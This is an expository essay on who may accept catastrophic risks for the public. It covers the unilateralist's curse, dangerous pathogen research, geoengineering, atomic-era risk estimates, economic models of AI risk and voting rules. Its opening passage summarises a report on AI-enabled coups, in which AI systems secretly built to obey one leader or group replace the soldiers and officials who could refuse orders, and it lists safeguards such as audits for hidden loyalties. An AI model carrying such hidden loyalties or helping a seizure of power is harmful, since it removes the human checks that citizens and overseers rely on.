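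More recent work suggests that a tyranny might not need a world government or an immortal dictator. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought point out that anyone who seizes power has always needed the help of many people. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, as Soviet troops did during the attempted coup by hardliners in Moscow in August 1991. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could seize power without their consent.

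The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of government could order AI systems that obeyed only him, an executive or engineer could secretly build such loyalty into systems that others trusted, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. Emergency powers would make some of these easier. A president who took control of a country's AI companies to prevent a catastrophe would have a respectable reason to concentrate the capabilities that a coup would require.

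Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, that independent auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful ones. These safeguards require courts, legislators and rival organisations that can say no to whoever is in charge, though not a vote on every technical decision. A government that invokes an existential emergency may well treat them as obstacles.

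## When one actor can decide for everyone

Spreading power among many people makes a society safer only if they have to act together. If each can act alone, the most optimistic person can decide for everyone. In the 1850s many landowners in Australia could have released wild rabbits, and hardly any did. Then in 1859 Thomas Austin, who didn't need anyone else's agreement, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

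When any one of many well-meaning actors can carry out a harmful act alone, the act tends to happen, because one of them is likely to misjudge it as beneficial. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

### The arithmetic of acting alone

In one model of this problem, an act has a true value for the common good, which may be negative. Each actor estimates this value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Let *p* be the chance that an actor mistakes a harmful act for a good one. If *N* actors make independent errors, all of them hold back from a harmful act with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

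Suppose each actor, though not reckless, has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging a harmful act good. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that somebody does it is 41 per cent with five actors and 88 per cent with 20. If three of five actors had to agree first, the chance would be below 1 per cent.

Under the jury theorem, a majority's judgment can become more reliable as a group grows. But when anyone can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member's judgment becomes less reliable as the group grows. A similar problem occurs in auctions. If 20 companies bid for an oilfield, the winner is probably the one that most overestimated the oil, so it pays too much. But the company loses its own money, whereas a scientist who misjudges a virus may harm everyone.

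In the model, somebody is likely to misjudge even a catastrophic act and carry it out if enough actors are able to. If errors in judging an act's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an act with a true value of −1 looks good to about 16 per cent of actors, and an act with a value of −3 looks good to only about one in 740. Five actors would almost certainly leave the worse act alone, but if 1,000 could do it, the chance that at least one would is 74 per cent. A technology can therefore become more dangerous just by becoming cheaper, because more people can use it, even if everyone's judgment is as good as before.

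Real actors' errors are rarely independent. Suppose the published evidence misleads all the actors at once 5 per cent of the time, and that otherwise each errs independently, just often enough to keep each actor's overall error rate at 10 per cent. Compared with fully independent errors, the chance that at least one of five acts wrongly falls from 41 to 28 per cent, because mistakes tend to coincide. But the chance that a majority errs rises from below 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Correlation therefore weakens the curse but also makes voting less effective against it. If all actors always made the same mistakes, the risk would not depend on how many there were, and voting would not reduce it.

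### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias towards action.

Sharing information is the most obvious way to follow it. If five laboratories compared their data, the one with the unusual result might find its mistake. But actors don't always know who else is in their position, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act. People can also still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

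An actor who can't consult the others can still reason about them. Her decision matters only if nobody else acts, which would mean that everyone else, with judgment as good as hers, thought the act harmful. She should therefore require a higher estimate of the act's value before going ahead. In one version of the model, a single actor should act whenever her estimate is above zero, but two actors should each require at least 0.54, and four should each require 1.

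*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that if everyone stayed silent on these grounds, nobody could learn anything from the others' silence, and each would again have a reason to trust her own judgment. One solution is for each actor who favours going ahead to do so only some of the time. Imagine 15 scientists who can each publish a risky paper and who each have a 75 per cent chance of judging it correctly. If they all simply trusted their own judgment, a harmful paper would appear 99 per cent of the time. Under the post's solution, each scientist who thinks the paper is good has about a 15 per cent chance of publishing it. The chance that a harmful paper appears then falls to about 43 per cent, but a good paper stays unpublished about 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would make either mistake less than 2 per cent of the time, so the scientists would do much better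 by consulting each other than by reasoning alone.

The remaining option is for actors to keep their opinions but give up the decision, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". They can defer to the law or to a vote among those able to act. If they can't communicate, they can do what they think such a vote would have decided. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the five actors decide, would cut the chance of the harmful act from 41 to 10 per cent. National laws can prevent the curse within a country, but not between countries, where the most permissive government takes the place of the most optimistic actor.

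Armstrong (2016) writes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society already has safeguards against the curse for many ordinary decisions. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Existential risks from emerging technologies can easily fall into all three categories.

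### When one veto is enough

The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block a good act. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution alone. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a good resolution for a harmful one, the Council would reject 41 per cent of good resolutions. Real vetoes often reflect national interests, but some may be honest mistakes.

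For five actors who each err independently 10 per cent of the time in both directions, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Number who must agree | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act does not |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. Requiring four votes would stop one good project in twelve. Stopping that many may be reasonable if the harmful projects could kill everyone, but it would be far too many for most medical research.

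*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has usually worked out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse partly offset this conformity. For existential risk, a good record also can't show that the next act will be safe, because history includes only acts that humanity survived.

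### Curses and races

The unilateralist's curse can arise even among people with no selfish motives. In a race, actors go ahead despite agreeing about the danger, because each fears what will happen if a rival gets there first.

Suppose two countries both think a new weapon would make the world worse. Each would most like to be the only one to have it, and would least like its rival to be the only one. Between those extremes, each would rather that neither had it than that both did. Whatever the other country does, each does better by building the weapon. So both build it, although both would prefer that neither had it. Sharing their views wouldn't help, because neither has misjudged the weapon, and a vote would help only if each could trust the other to obey the result.

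*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes commitment devices, which make people keep their promises by penalising them if they don't or by removing their other options. A commitment can also depend on what others do. Under an arms treaty with inspections, for example, each side can hold back as long as inspectors confirm that the other is doing so. AI companies that fear both their own technology and their rivals would need a similar way to bind themselves.

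The two problems can overlap. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to think that Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he told colleagues about his idea. Bostrom and colleagues write that this triggered Britain's bomb project, and present it as a possible case of the curse. It looks more like a race, since fear of a rival changed Rotblat's mind. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb. Better information can prevent a race when the supposed rival isn't competing.

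### Publishing research on dangerous pathogens

In 2011, two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to study how flu might spread among people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first recommended publishing the papers without certain details. It met again in March 2012, after the scientists had revised the papers and supplied more data.

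NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. Most members thought Fouchier's mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne, but the minority, who had read the same manuscript, thought they did. New information had changed many members' minds, but a third of the board still disagreed with the majority on a mainly technical question.

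After the board gave its advice, the Dutch government still had power over Fouchier's paper. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that American health officials had accepted the advice while the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his manuscript. The Dutch government later gave him permission, and both papers appeared that year.

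A later case shows what can happen when no authority decides for everyone. David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century and officially survives in only two laboratories. The journal PLOS One published the team's paper in January 2018, after its review committee unanimously judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Other journals had rejected the paper, at least partly over biosecurity, according to Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018).

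Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, points out that a paper can be published as long as one journal accepts it, however many refuse. He also objects that the experiment had only local approval even though its danger was global. Evans had clearance from his university's biosafety officers, but the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research, of which he was a member, learned of the experiment only after he had finished. Earlier consultation might have made the synthesis unnecessary, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later said it would have shared a strain of horsepox it already had.

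Evans defended himself in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, saying that he had described nothing new to the field and that many other scientists could do the same. The biosecurity researcher Greg Koblentz replied that the promised benefits were illusory. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asks whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. It has the same structure, since several journals considered the same paper and the most favourable one determined whether it was published. It is less certain whether PLOS One made a mistake, because experts disagreed about how much the paper would help someone trying to make smallpox.

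In July, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy banning federal funding for several kinds of research that make pathogens more dangerous, including recreating extinct ones. A single national body will review borderline proposals, replacing many separate judgments with one. But the government acknowledges that it needs further legislation to stop privately funded work, and the policy wouldn't bind a foreign laboratory that took no American money. The American Society for Microbiology raised the veto problem in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warning that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

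### Private plans to cool the planet

Bostrom and colleagues imagine 20 countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead. In 2016, Armstrong thought that international negotiations would probably prevent anything like this, and that a single city was very unlikely to start such a project over the world's objections. Private companies have since entered the field.

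The American startup Make Sunsets launches balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. It released some in Mexico in 2022 without authorisation. Its balloons carry far too little sulphur dioxide to cool the planet noticeably. Kloosterman (2026) reported in December that the company had 13 months of cash left (*What happened to Make Sunsets?*).

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is a more serious prospect. It has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell its system to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, argues in Marcus's *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that it would be irresponsible not to have the technology ready if governments need it.

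Reports have conflicted about Stardust's plans. In March, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that outdoor experiments could begin as early as April. But in April, Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026) reported that Yedvab had promised not to run field tests until specific rules exist. If he keeps this promise, Stardust won't be acting unilaterally. The company's success could still worsen the curse by giving many more governments the means to cool the planet alone.

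International rules on geoengineering are weak. IO+ explains that the UN biodiversity convention discourages large-scale geoengineering but doesn't expressly forbid small commercial experiments. Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that two resolutions on reflecting sunlight came before the UN Environment Assembly and neither passed. Lazard also finds that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage, which could turn a problem of honest misjudgment into a race.

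The risk of misjudgment is high too. Particles in the stratosphere could start to lower global temperatures within months, but climate models disagree about whether some regions would get more rain or less. Gruener (2026) says in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of research, nobody knows whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. Governments that relied on the same few models could all make the same mistake.

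More than 250 researchers, advocates and funders discussed such interventions at a closed summit in Reykjavik in October 2026. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. People outside the field have mostly had influence by stopping experiments. Residents of Alameda, California, helped end a test with sea salt in 2024, and the Saami people of Scandinavia opposed a Swedish project that its organisers abandoned in 2021. Stopping experiments protects people who had no say in them, but it may also prevent research that would show whether the technology is too dangerous to use.

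### Whose judgment to pool

The unilateralist's curse is a good argument for making people decide together, but it doesn't show that the decision should be democratic. Giving the decision to a king or a committee of virologists would also solve the problem. A majority vote also corrects some individual errors, but five competent laboratories could get that benefit by voting only among themselves.

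Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. Those able to act are often easy to identify, but they may be unusually optimistic. Suppose 100 laboratories consider developing a harmful technique, and each has a 10 per cent chance of thinking it good. On average, ten will develop it. A vote among those ten would be unanimous and wrong, while a vote among all 100 would almost certainly stop them. This is a reason to include competent people who chose not to build the technology, but it isn't a reason to include the public. There can also be reasons to exclude someone able to act. If four countries agree to obey a vote and a fifth plans to go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to let the fifth vote.

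We need a further argument for including everyone affected. The model assumes that an act has one true value, which everyone is trying to estimate. But as Dahl argued about nuclear strategy, people can agree on the odds and still disagree about which gamble to take. The case for consulting the public depends on that disagreement and on what people owe to those they endanger.

Acting alone can serve democracy. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, figured out how the hydrogen bomb works, which probably only four governments knew. They published it because they thought secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Those who already knew the secret would presumably have voted against publication, but they were largely the people whose control the staff were challenging. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with Daniel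 Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and suggest that a wider group of voters might have supported him. But the public can't properly judge whether to reveal a secret without learning much of what it contains.

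## How much risk a public may accept

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists in Berkeley had to work out whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller had noticed that the bomb would produce heat never before seen on Earth. In hot enough air, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy that made other nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

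A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists explained that hot air radiates energy away faster than the reactions can supply it, so the fire goes out. It still allowed a "distant probability" that burning could spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with checking whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But secrecy prevented any outside review, and people who wanted their country to have the bomb had a motive to find it safe. He doubts that one nation, let alone a few scientists, had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was thorough enough. He also cites the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The designers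 had spent much longer on that calculation than the Berkeley group spent on the atmosphere.

Ord suggests that a "red team" could have argued against going ahead while other physicists redid the calculation independently. Both groups could have worked in secret, but neither would have settled how small the remaining risk had to be. According to Time, Bethe assured a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea was extremely unlikely, but by then the war was over and three bombs had exploded.

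### Compton's "three in a million"

Writers often credit Compton with a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The limit comes from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly* of 8 March 1959, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

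Nobody has found a calculation that gives Compton's figure of three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, saw nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive a probability. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had also written in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he never issued a correction, though he died only three years after Buck's article appeared. Later retellings have added errors. Horgan's article, for example, gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the original figure.

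The figure of three in a million is therefore worthless as an estimate of the danger. At most it shows what one official, Compton, thought acceptable in a war against Nazi Germany. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The figure is weak evidence even of Compton's view, because in the same article he says it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run a chance of ending humanity.

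Kent considered a newer case, the particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would consume the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. One team also used astronomical observations to put the chance below one in 50 million over ten years, and called that safe. Kent multiplied this limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubts that any government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. Kent stresses that the true risk may well have been zero, but anyone who relies on the upper limit alone has to be willing to accept a risk that large.

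Some of the officials involved considered an "asteroid test", which would allow any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. He wants people to agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a particular experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it. This would make it harder to choose a limit to suit the experiment. But Kent concedes that a limit based only on deaths leaves out possible benefits.

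### Putting the benefits into the calculation

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, includes the gains. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers an AI that would make everyone much richer but might kill them all. He uses a utility function, *U*, which assigns a number to how good life is at each level of consumption, with death set at zero. If *d* is the chance of extinction, the gamble is worth taking when

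(1 − *d*) × *U*(after) ≥ *U*(before).

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − *U*(before)/*U*(after).

To use the formula, we need to know how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. We also need to know how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. With stronger diminishing returns, such as a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so no amount of money can improve life beyond a certain limit.

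Suppose success would immediately and permanently multiply everyone's consumption by ten and change nothing else. Call today's average consumption 1 and today's utility 6.

- **Logarithmic utility:** success raises utility to 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.3, about 28 per cent.
- **Curvature of 2:** utility is 7 − 1/consumption, so success raises it from 6 to 6.9. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.9, about 13 per cent.

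With a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth would raise the limit to only 14 per cent. With logarithmic utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain death, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

In his own estimates, Jones assumes that people would get 2 per cent richer each year without the AI and 10 per cent richer with it. The limit is then about 35 per cent with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9 per cent with a curvature of 2 and 1.9 per cent with a curvature of 3.

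The answer can also depend heavily on small differences in the risk. In another version of the model, a society chooses how many years to run an AI that adds 10 per cent to consumption each year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. It should continue as long as the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life is less than the growth. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the expected loss is equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent growth, so the society should start. With logarithmic utility, it should continue for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer if it survived but carry a one in three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, it should stop after four and a half years. Doubling the yearly risk to 2 per cent raises the expected loss to 12 per cent, so the society should never start, and experts on existential risk disagree by much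 more than a factor of two.

### Agreeing on the facts and still disagreeing

Suppose everyone accepts that the AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise make them ten times richer. In the worked example, someone with logarithmic utility would vote for it and someone with a curvature of 2 would vote against it. Neither has misunderstood the science, and more research on AI would not resolve their disagreement.

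People with the same attitude to money can also disagree because they have different amounts of it. Richer people have less to gain from money and more to lose by dying, so they accept less risk. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes a quarter of the average would accept a risk of up to 55 per cent for a tenfold gain. Someone who consumes half the average would accept 26 per cent, and someone who consumes twice the average only 6 per cent.

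A cautious policy does not necessarily protect the vulnerable. A ban that suits comfortable citizens of rich countries could deny poorer people a gamble they would choose to take. But the calculation assumes that the poor would receive their tenfold gain. If the owners of the technology kept most of that gain, the poor would have much less reason to accept the danger.

Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

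### Longer lives and later generations

Extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer, but extra years of life may not. If the AI also halved the death rate, Jones's limit for a curvature of 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *d* is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it would increase life expectancy when (1 − *d*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If success added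 only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure depends on counting 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom admits that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. When he allows for this, and for safety research that lowers the risk over time, he often finds a delay best, usually of months or a few years. He also notes that old, sick and poor people have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

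Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that besides long lives for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Someone agreed but pointed out that people also want their parents to live, and that this is a reason to hurry.

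Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. Including them can greatly reduce the risk a public may accept. When Jones gives the future more weight, the limit for an AI that brings infinite wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with a curvature of 2, and it approaches zero if the future counts fully and has no end. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Schmidt and Barrett cite, thinks humanity is unlikely to last more than a few thousand years. If he is right, the limit would stay above zero.

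But if the AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises Jones's limit to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. This result depends on the choice being now or never. Suppose a safer route would bring the same medical advances a hundred years later. Waiting would deny them to people alive today, which is a terrible loss, but nearly all future people would still get them. Future generations would have a strong interest in waiting, and many living people in going ahead. Jones recognises that delay may be best if it makes AI safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends the model to allow pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

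### How sure to be before an irreversible step

The same reasoning gives a general rule for decisions under uncertainty. Let *L* be the cost of wrongly going ahead, *B* the cost of wrongly stopping, and *p* the probability that the technology is safe. Going ahead has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, and stopping has an expected cost of *p* × *B*. A group should therefore go ahead only if

*p* ≥ *L*/(*L* + *B*).

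If wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back are equally bad, the group needs to be at least 50 per cent sure that the technology is safe. If wrongly going ahead is nine times as bad, the group needs to be at least 90 per cent sure. In the worked example with a curvature of 2, failure would mean a loss of 6 and success a gain of 0.9, so the group needs to be at least 6/6.9, or 87 per cent, sure, which is equivalent to the 13 per cent limit on the risk of failure.

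The threshold is higher still if the group can wait, because if it wrongly stops, it loses only the benefits it would have had during the delay. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and a year of research would show for certain whether the technology was safe. Each person would lose 0.9 by waiting if it was safe, and 240 (6 a year for 40 years) by going ahead if it was not. The group should then skip the research only if it is already about 99.6 per cent sure that the technology is safe. Real research rarely gives certain answers, so the true threshold would usually be lower. People who die during the delay would also lose much more than 0.9.

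A narrow vote does little to justify that much confidence. Eleven experts might each be right 60 per cent of the time, make independent errors, and begin with no reason to favour either answer. If six think the technology is safe and five think it dangerous, five votes on each side cancel and one remains, so the group should be only 60 per cent confident that it is safe. A vote of eight to three would raise that to about 88 per cent, just enough for the now-or-never case. Even a unanimous vote would raise it to slightly less than 99 per cent, which is too low to justify skipping the research.

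In this model the lead in votes matters, not the percentage, so a 51 per cent majority among a million voters would be almost conclusive, but only if their errors were independent.

### Majority, supermajority and unanimity

In March 1939 Enrico Fermi wanted to publish work suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and Leo Szilard and Edward Teller did not. According to Szilard, Fermi said that "after all this was a democracy" and went along with the majority. Ord explains that a vote like this in effect adopts the median estimate of whether an act is worthwhile.

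A vote can also combine people's attitudes to risk. Suppose nine citizens agree on how dangerous a technology is, but the highest risks they would accept are 0, 1, 3, 6, 13, 20, 28, 40 and 55 per cent. Each votes for the technology if its risk is no higher than their limit. Under majority rule, the technology is approved if its risk is at most 13 per cent, the median voter's limit. If approval requires more votes, the threshold is the limit of a more cautious voter.

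| Votes needed, out of nine | Highest risk the group would approve |
|---|---|
| Five (majority) | 13% |
| Six (two-thirds) | 6% |
| Eight | 1% |
| Nine (unanimity) | 0% |

A unanimity rule would let the most cautious person decide for everyone, which would bring back the stalemates Hansson described. Majority rule would let five citizens expose the other four to a risk of death they consider far too high. A two-thirds rule is a compromise. Many countries already require something like it to amend their constitutions, even though later generations can reverse an amendment.

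A supermajority rule makes a "no" vote count for more than a "yes". Under a two-thirds rule, just over a third of voters can defeat the rest. One objection is that this is undemocratic, but every citizen has the same power, since anyone may vote either way. The rule favours rejecting a proposal over approving it, and there is good reason to do so when only the rejection can be undone.

A better objection is that keeping things as they are may also be dangerous. If an asteroid were approaching, requiring two-thirds of a parliament to approve deflecting it could get everyone killed. Bostrom's surgery comparison makes the same point about ordinary deaths. So the higher requirement should apply to whichever choice risks an irreversible loss, even if that choice is inaction. Sometimes both choices risk one, as they would if deflecting the asteroid could go disastrously wrong. Then there is no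 cautious default, and a simple majority again looks reasonable.

No formula gives the right size for the supermajority. A threshold of 87 per cent confidence concerns the evidence, so it does not mean that 87 per cent of people must vote yes. A country could set separate requirements for evidence and agreement, for example by asking independent reviewers to certify that the risk was below an agreed limit before a two-thirds vote in parliament.

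### What citizens would pay for safety

Governments also have to decide how much to spend on making a catastrophe less likely. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) recommends the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use in areas like road safety. This analysis starts from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That is close to the value of a life that Jones uses.

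This standard would justify a lot of spending to prevent catastrophes. If a ten-year programme reduced the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 330,000 citizens on average in a country of 330 million. With each life valued at $10 million, the programme would be worth up to $3.3 trillion, or $1,000 per citizen per year, without counting foreigners or future people.

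Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument would justify too much spending. If a government valued the lives of 100 trillion future people at $10 million each, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $1,000 trillion, several years of the world's output. No democratic government could impose that cost and stay in office, and Shulman and Thornley think it would be wrong to try. They would let governments spend extra on future generations, but only about as much as living citizens are willing to give. They think longtermists who want more should persuade the public to be more generous.

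This standard is modest and attractive, but it has several problems. A country of ten million people would value the same programme at only $100 billion, although it would protect all eight billion people on Earth. Each country would have a reason to wait for others to pay. Poor people also pay less for safety because they have less money, not because their lives matter less. A government can use the same value for each citizen's life, but a poor country's figure would still be lower than a rich one's.

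It is also unclear why the standard should be an upper limit. Governments often adopt safety measures that cost more than the test allows, and few people call them undemocratic. Halving everyone's income to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million would be objectionable, but the objection seems to be to the size of the sacrifice. It doesn't show that a government must reject every small measure that fails the test.

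The amount people would pay to avoid a danger is a poor guide to the amount they would accept to face it. Someone who can spare only $100 might pay it to remove a one in 100,000 chance of death, yet refuse $1,000 from a company that wanted to expose her to the same chance. A government can use that $100 figure to help decide how much to spend on protecting her, but her willingness to pay it doesn't give the company permission to endanger her at that price.

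## How speed and secrecy shut citizens out

A company can get someone's consent to a risk only if it asks her before it acts and tells her honestly what the risk is. The same is true of a whole public. Citizens with equal votes and sound judgment still have no say if the decision is made before they hear of it, or if officials keep the important facts from them.

### Why legitimate decisions take time

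Suppose a laboratory applies for a licence to run an experiment with a tiny chance of killing everyone. It has to publish its estimate of the danger, and independent scientists need time to check it. Residents and foreign governments have to read the results and raise objections, and the laboratory has to answer them. Parties in parliament have to form a majority, often by changing the terms. Anyone who thinks the licence is unlawful needs a chance to challenge it in court before the experiment starts. If these steps take four, four, six and ten months, the decision takes two years.

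Rushing a decision makes it less fair as well as less careful. A company with a legal department can answer a public consultation in a week, but a residents' association that meets once a month can't, so a short deadline gives the company more influence.

An appeal is also useless if the court rules too late. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it because they feared it could destroy the Earth. The court refused to delay the start, and a spokesperson said that a full ruling could take several years. Physicists had good reasons to think the collider was safe, but if they had been wrong, the Earth could have been destroyed before the court ruled.

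Some delays have no such justification. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2017) distinguishes slowness built into democracy by design from slowness that is a symptom of its malfunction. A year of hearings about the laboratory would be the first kind, while a year's wait because a committee chairman refuses to schedule a vote on a bill would be the second. Citizens would lose nothing if parliament eliminated that second kind of delay.

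### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a parliament that could act overnight would face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

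Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted their effects on air quality or on society. Now the effects are obvious, but changing the car also means changing roads, suburbs, fuel supplies and millions of jobs.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility is expensive, and that developers can't tell how much of it is worth paying for unless they can predict how bad the mistakes will be. He thinks prediction is usually possible to some degree. For example, the effects of adopting electric cars were much easier to predict in 1990 than the effects of the car were in 1908, though nobody could predict all of them.

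Croy's objection is weaker for existential risks, because people who know only that a mistake could be permanent already have a strong reason to make sacrifices for flexibility. But flexibility may not be possible. If the first serious mistake could kill everyone, following Collingridge's advice would mean avoiding the technology or testing it where it can't escape.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that societies have often managed better than the dilemma suggests. It describes three kinds of success:

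- **Familiar harms from new technologies.** A new type of factory may emit pollutants that regulators already know how to limit.
- **Complex systems with built-in precautions.** Nobody can foresee every way a nuclear power station or an airliner might fail. But both have several layers of protection and skilled operators, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules for them.
- **Dangerous research.** Scientists belong to small, close-knit communities, and many depend on public money, so governments can attach conditions to their work or suspend it.

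The third group includes early genetic engineering and particle colliders, which some experts feared could cause a global catastrophe. The article concedes that humanity's survival doesn't prove that the experts who approved this research judged the risk well, since they may just have been lucky.

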